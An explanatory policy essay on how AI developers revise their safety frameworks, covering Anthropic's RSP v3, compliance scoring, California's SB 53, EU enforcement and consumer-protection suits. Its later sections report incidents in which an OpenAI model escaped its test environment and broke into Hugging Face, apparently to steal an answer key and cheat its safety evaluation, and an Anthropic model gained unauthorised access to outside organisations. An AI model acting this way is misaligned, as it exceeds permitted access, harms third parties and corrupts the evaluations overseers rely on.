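Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

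In announcing the revision, Anthropic (2026) also explained that it had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about danger. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to do the same. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

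Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped and had begun to put competitiveness first. One company might be unable to build some future safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining those safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

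In *TIME*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, denied that this was a U-turn. The company kept its existing safeguards and must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, including some used only internally. It must also publish a safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". If it relies heavily on competitors' conduct to justify going ahead with a dangerous model, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the Risk Report.

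Anthropic must get outside review of these reports only when both the model can compress two years of AI progress into one and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions.

### Anthropic's critics

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that others had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them even if they later wanted to act otherwise. When someone complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pause commitment. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated clear lines, not that Anthropic would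 never move them.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, accused Anthropic and its staff of using how firm the promise seemed to dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety. He said they had also used it to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed, writing that the first policy and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than made sense, and that this deserved criticism. But he thought that voluntary commitments had been a way to test rules before they became law, and that the test had exposed a bad rule.

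Defenders can point out that the policy always had an exception for competitors. thezvi replied that the previous exception applied only if a rival had passed a threshold first or was about to, and if Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic can now be the first to reach a dangerous level. Habryka concluded that a company that revises its promises this freely should say it is "intending" to do something, not that it is committed.

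Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, liked the new reports but worried about "frog-boiling". Without a fixed threshold at which somebody has to raise an alarm, the danger can rise a little with each model and never reach a point that forces a decision.

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, were more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, though they disliked the change at first. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly, and they preferred the last option. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause, and honest reporting about dangerous models may matter more than a promise that discourages it.

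They still objected that other companies might copy the looser promises without the new reports. They also argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have bound itself to less demanding measures, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before it releases its most capable models. This last point is difficult to answer, because competition may explain why a company will not stop alone, but hiring a fixed number of safety staff would hardly make it lose the race.

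Both sides agree on more than the headlines suggested. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable", and thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break its promise. They blame the company mainly for making the promise and letting people believe it. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and the emergency exception shows it had thought about them.

### The Pentagon and the timing

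Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum over military use. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". The evidence that the two events were connected is weak. According to Thomas, staff were discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and drafts close to the final text had circulated for at least three months. The ultimatum was also about different limits, which Anthropic kept.

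On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped that requirement. The old threshold may have been too subjective to be useful, as Anthropic's difficulty in applying it suggests, but the change also removed a requirement that Anthropic might soon have had to meet. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway.

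Later versions have been less dramatic. In April, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic clarified that it remained "free to take measures such as pausing". This doesn't commit the company to anything, since any company may stop its own work. Version 3.2, later that month, did tighten the commitments by letting the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

### Why commitments weaken

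Competition is the explanation for weaker or altered commitments that has the best direct evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI both cite competitors in their revised texts. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision also let the company consider competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy its own. But companies have reason to prefer this explanation, because it puts the responsibility on their competitors.

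Learning explains some changes better. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. The company once finished them three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had forced its teams to test often instead of well. That reason is believable, but the change also removed a deadline that Anthropic had missed. Early promises that were too detailed would naturally become looser as companies tried to follow them. But companies should sometimes learn that a promise was too weak, too, and they strengthened existing commitments only a third as often as they weakened them.

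Legal caution is easiest to see in small changes. Microsoft said it had changed its timetable to match its legal obligations, and the EU Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements twice as often, so the legal minimum seems to have weakened a voluntary promise. xAI's new wording on risk also resembles the language of the Code, whose safety chapter it signed. Yet weakening did not become more common after California's law on frameworks took effect in January 2026. It made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before the law and 72% after, though there were too few revisions to settle the question.

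Ordinary gaps in record-keeping, rather than any of these reasons, probably explain much of why companies leave changes out of their summaries. The people who write a changelog describe the themes they had in mind, such as "less prescriptive" safeguards, rather than list each sentence that changed. Zhu notes that this would affect strengthened and weakened commitments alike, and that the higher omission figure for weakened commitments fits organisations that advertise what they add and say little about what they loosen. Since the two figures are nearly equal on the lenient reading, poor records remain a good explanation for most of the complete omissions, but a worse one for a change as prominent as Google's removal of its weapons pledge.

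### Listing every change

Zhu proposes that companies list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. Stelling and colleagues had warned that without such records, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise. California's law and the EU Code already require companies to explain revisions, but a company can explain why it revised a policy without disclosing most of the changes.

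Longer explanations of revisions do not seem to be more complete. Anthropic did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes in version 3.0, even though its account ran to more than 14,000 words. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower silent revision rates, although eight revisions are too few to be sure.

A marked-up copy that shows every edit is more informative about changes than a written summary. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu tested the method on the small revision that followed. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries alone left two of them partly or wholly unannounced. But a marked-up copy gives a corrected comma the same prominence as a deleted commitment, and after a complete rewrite it would mark almost every line.

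A list avoids that problem, though the company would still decide which changes were material and could describe a weaker promise as a clarification. Readers would at least know which sentence to check. Microsoft's entry about its "update cadence" might become:

> Weakened: we will discuss improvements to this framework at least every twelve months. Previously: every six months.

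## What happens when conduct and law test the wording

If a company listed every change to its framework, readers could follow its promises more easily but still wouldn't know whether it kept them. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing companies' promises with what the companies later published about their conduct. In 2026, California and the EU gained powers to fine AI developers for breaching certain safety duties, so a regulator or court may soon have to decide what a particular phrase requires.

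### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments, which De Waal and Davis list in *Seven Leading AI Development Firms Agree to Conduct Principles*, include testing major new models, sharing information about risks and protecting *model weights*, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

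*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the text of the commitments into 30 indicators, each a word-for-word excerpt. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, using documents available by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

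The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. They averaged 64% on public reporting but only 35% on *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They did best on labelling AI-generated images and audio, at 92%, partly because companies that made no image or audio models usually got full marks. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

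Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. The study reports it as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir gets full marks in the tables but zero in the text.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep details of their security private. The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, it required nothing of a company whose new models never overtook the best ones already on sale. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the same company's previous best. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model, whichever version the company had signed.

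All 16 companies signed essentially the same commitments, so wording cannot explain much of the gap between scores of 13% and 83%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If so, some of the high scores may reflect what companies would have done anyway.

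### Specific and vague promises

Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, but they did not test whether companies keep precise promises more often than vague ones. Their scores allow a rough comparison, although classifying a promise as precise or vague is a matter of judgement.

| Promise | Wording | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | Specific | 16 |
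| Report safety evaluations | Specific, but only as far as publication is responsible | 5 |
| Cover five listed kinds of risk in testing | Specific | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Specific | 1 or 2 |
| Advance AI safety research | Vague | 12 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |
| Support initiatives that help citizens understand AI | Vague | 0 |

Specific promises show no clear advantage over vague ones. The cost of an action and the reward for publicising it seem to explain these scores better than the precision of the promise does. Every company described what its model could do, which also helps sell the model. A programme to catch disloyal staff costs money and brings in no customers, and describing it publicly may help the people it is meant to catch.

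The scores on vague promises also depend heavily on the scorer. Wang and colleagues generally gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions worked against the promise. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter about empowering safety teams. They looked for evidence that a company had given its team adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection passed.

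Precise wording did make failures easier to find. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that, a year after the first companies signed, independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. The commitments name this risk, so anyone could compare the companies' tests with the text. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

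The promise of *bug bounties*, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, was much harder to break. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems from their programmes, such as tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman thought even a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies".

None of these checks shows what the commitments changed. *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, the Benton Institute's summary of an MIT Technology Review investigation, reports that companies did more red-teaming and watermarking but leaves unclear how much the commitments contributed. Wang and colleagues want companies to report after six months what they did under each promise, partly to show whether they would have done it anyway.

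### A code of ethics in an experiment

Researchers can isolate the effect of a text by showing it to some people and not to others. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) did this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers how they would respond to 11 short scenarios involving ethical problems at work. They told some participants to consider the code first and compared their answers with those of a control group.

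Emerson Murphy-Hill told his university's news service that reading the code beforehand "did not appear to influence" participants' responses (NC State, 2018).

The experiment tested a single exposure to a general, unenforced code and measured what people said they would do. It could have missed a small effect. It did not compare firm wording with loose wording, so a stricter code might or might not have worked better. A company can also turn a principle into a required step, such as a test that blocks a release until somebody signs off. That could change conduct even if nobody on the team reads the principle.

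News of real misconduct may have influenced the developers more. According to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research, participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. This comparison used a very small sample, and people who follow such stories may already care more about ethics.

### Strategies and practices at 2,972 companies

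Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers far more companies, most of which use AI rather than develop the leading models. It compares public disclosures from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors with practices based on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation.

| What companies disclose | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
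| A strategy aligned with a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| No assessment of AI's impact | 72% |

Companies were therefore over three times as likely to publish an AI strategy as a human oversight policy. This fits the complaint that general statements are easier to produce than procedures. However, both figures measure what companies publish, and a bank has more reason to tell investors about its AI strategy than about its internal oversight rules. An AI strategy may also be a growth plan with no ethical principles.

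Among the companies that named a governance framework, 53% cited the EU AI Act. Those that cited it make up only about 7% of the whole sample, but the result suggests that a binding law gets companies' attention even when dozens of voluntary texts are available.

### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

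This changes what a company risks by writing "will". Suppose one developer's framework says, "We will have an outside laboratory test every new model," and another's says, "We may consult outside experts where appropriate." Each then releases a model that no outsider has tested. Only the first company has broken its framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty from it without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

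The law makes companies' promises enforceable only when they concern catastrophic risk. ETO AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The law leaves a company's general principles on fairness or privacy voluntary.

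The penalty is also small relative to the revenue of the companies concerned. A developer counts as large only if its yearly revenue is more than $500 million, so a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers also exempted misleading statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the law after the technology industry lobbied them.

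### An incentive to write cautiously

In the example of the two frameworks, the state can punish only the company that promised more. A lawyer could reduce the risk of punishment by changing "will" to "may" before publication, without changing the company's safety practices. The law might then lead companies to make weaker promises than they did when nobody could enforce them.

Anthropic's decision to write a separate document to meet legal requirements is the best evidence that the law affects drafting. Anthropic says much of this document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, evolved from practices it had followed for years. It says its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy", even where that policy goes beyond or differs from the law.

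The split may protect ambitious promises. If every sentence in the voluntary policy could lead to a fine, Anthropic would have reason to remove any promise it wasn't sure it could keep. But the split may also let Anthropic break its most prominent safety policy without breaking the framework that California enforces. No court has decided whether a company can separate its promises this way.

Zhu found that the compliance framework promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update, in almost the same words as the statute. The promise therefore adds nothing to the legal duty. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued four versions and removed the first three from the website that hosted them, so readers cannot check its published list of changes against the old texts.

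One company's choice does not establish a trend, and Zhu's comparison of revisions before and after the law took effect showed no increase in weakening. But companies may have drafted cautiously before 2026 because they saw the law coming, and the comparison would not detect that.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, gives a reason to worry about turning every promise into a legal duty. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. That "doesn't rely on commitments being ironclad", because the embarrassment of missing a target can be enough to motivate them. A company might set itself an easier target if missing it would be illegal rather than just embarrassing.

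California can limit the incentive to be vague by specifying how much a framework must contain. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the level of detail among the choices the state still has to make. If regulators required a named test for each kind of danger, a company could no longer avoid liability by leaving the test vague, though it could still choose an easy one.

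New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such laws, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### The first alleged violation

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the framework required for such models (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

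OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought that the framework was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI had instead explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

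Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but they usually hesitate to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. Under SB 53, the state may punish a company for breaking a rule that the company wrote, so there is an argument for either approach. If courts resolve ambiguities in companies' favor, companies will benefit from drafting ambiguously. A legislature could reduce that benefit by requiring companies to publish any interpretation of an unclear safeguard before they rely on it.

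The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine under the law is publicly known as of early December 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

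The law also failed to cover the break-in at Hugging Face in summer 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from its testing environment (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). During drafting, lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Such a change can matter more than the verb in a company's framework, because it removes an event from the law's reach.

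### EU enforcement

The same incident is part of the first known test of the EU's enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $300 million, 300 times the largest single penalty under SB 53.

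The AI Office sent its first requests for information that autumn. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

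On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".

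A case would depend partly on how far the AI Act's research exemption extends. Some lawyers think it protects both companies, because the break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat the break-ins as failures to assess risks during internal research.

A research exemption makes sense because developers have to test dangerous abilities before they can guard against them. But a broad exemption would leave out risks that arise before any customer has access to a model. A narrower exemption might apply only while the model stays inside a secure test environment. That would protect ordinary research but not a test in which a model breaks into another company's computers.

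### Liability for false safety claims

Older laws against deceiving customers do not require a safety framework. In August 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), says OpenAI's agent was trying to steal an answer key to cheat on its own safety evaluation. The coalition said OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). The letter demands answers, and no court has ruled on its claims.

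Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Its claims include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence and product liability, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. The complaint contrasts OpenAI's public statements about safety, including its mission to benefit "all of humanity", with alleged harms to users, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

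A sentence that no one could enforce as a promise can still be evidence that a company misled people. Companies' frameworks may provide more of this evidence. A lawyer quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* expects that consumers could use companies' disclosures in lawsuits over unfair and deceptive practices.

But deception law also gives companies a reason to use vague wording. American courts often treat broad boasts as *puffery*, sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on. If both claims were untrue, a company may escape liability for "we care deeply about safety" but not for "an outside laboratory tested this model". Securities law draws a similar line when investors claim that a company misled them. Investors would also have to show that the safety claim would matter to an investor's decision, which would be easier if a safety failure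 could stop a major product from going on sale.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | State consumer-protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can lead to a penalty | Breaking one's own framework, among other things | Failing to meet the Act's duties | Deceptive or unfair conduct |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The European Commission | State attorneys general and, in many states, consumers |
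| Does vague company wording help? | Yes, unless the state requires more detail | Less, because the duties come from the Act | Often, if a court considers it puffery |
| Public action by early December 2026 | An allegation, but no known fine | Requests for information; investigations reportedly planned | Florida's lawsuit and the coalition's letter |

The EU's approach gives companies the least reason to weaken their promises, because they must assess and reduce risk whatever they promise. But regulators must decide what counts as adequate risk reduction for a technology that developers understand better than they do. California avoids much of that problem by letting each company set its own standard.

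### Industry-backed law and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules that would take much of this choice away from companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

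David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge seems plausible because Anthropic already has staff who assess risks and work with outside testers, while a new competitor would have to hire such staff. Rules that every developer must follow would also remove the disadvantage of being careful alone, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause.

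Anthropic's support for SB 53 raised a similar question. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed. A company has an obvious interest in a law that costs it little and makes its competitors meet the same standard. It might also sincerely believe that the practices prevent disasters and that others should adopt them.

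These interests do not make a law weak. A government that can block training runs could block one of Anthropic's, and a waiting period could delay its strongest models. The proposals would also give outsiders a say in judging a company's safety, which voluntary frameworks mostly leave to the company. The changes to SB 53 fit the idea of regulatory capture at least as well as these proposals do. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty by 90% and narrowed the range of reportable incidents, which reduced the law's burden on the whole industry.

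Whether Amodei's plan would favour large companies depends on details a bill would have to settle. If "much stronger" meant stronger than any model on the market, the waiting period would fall mainly on the leaders. If it meant stronger than the developer's own previous model, a small company making a big advance would also have to wait, even if it was still behind Anthropic. The White House commitments switched between these two definitions in 2023. Companies' requests about clauses like this one would be better evidence of capture than their support for the bill as a whole.
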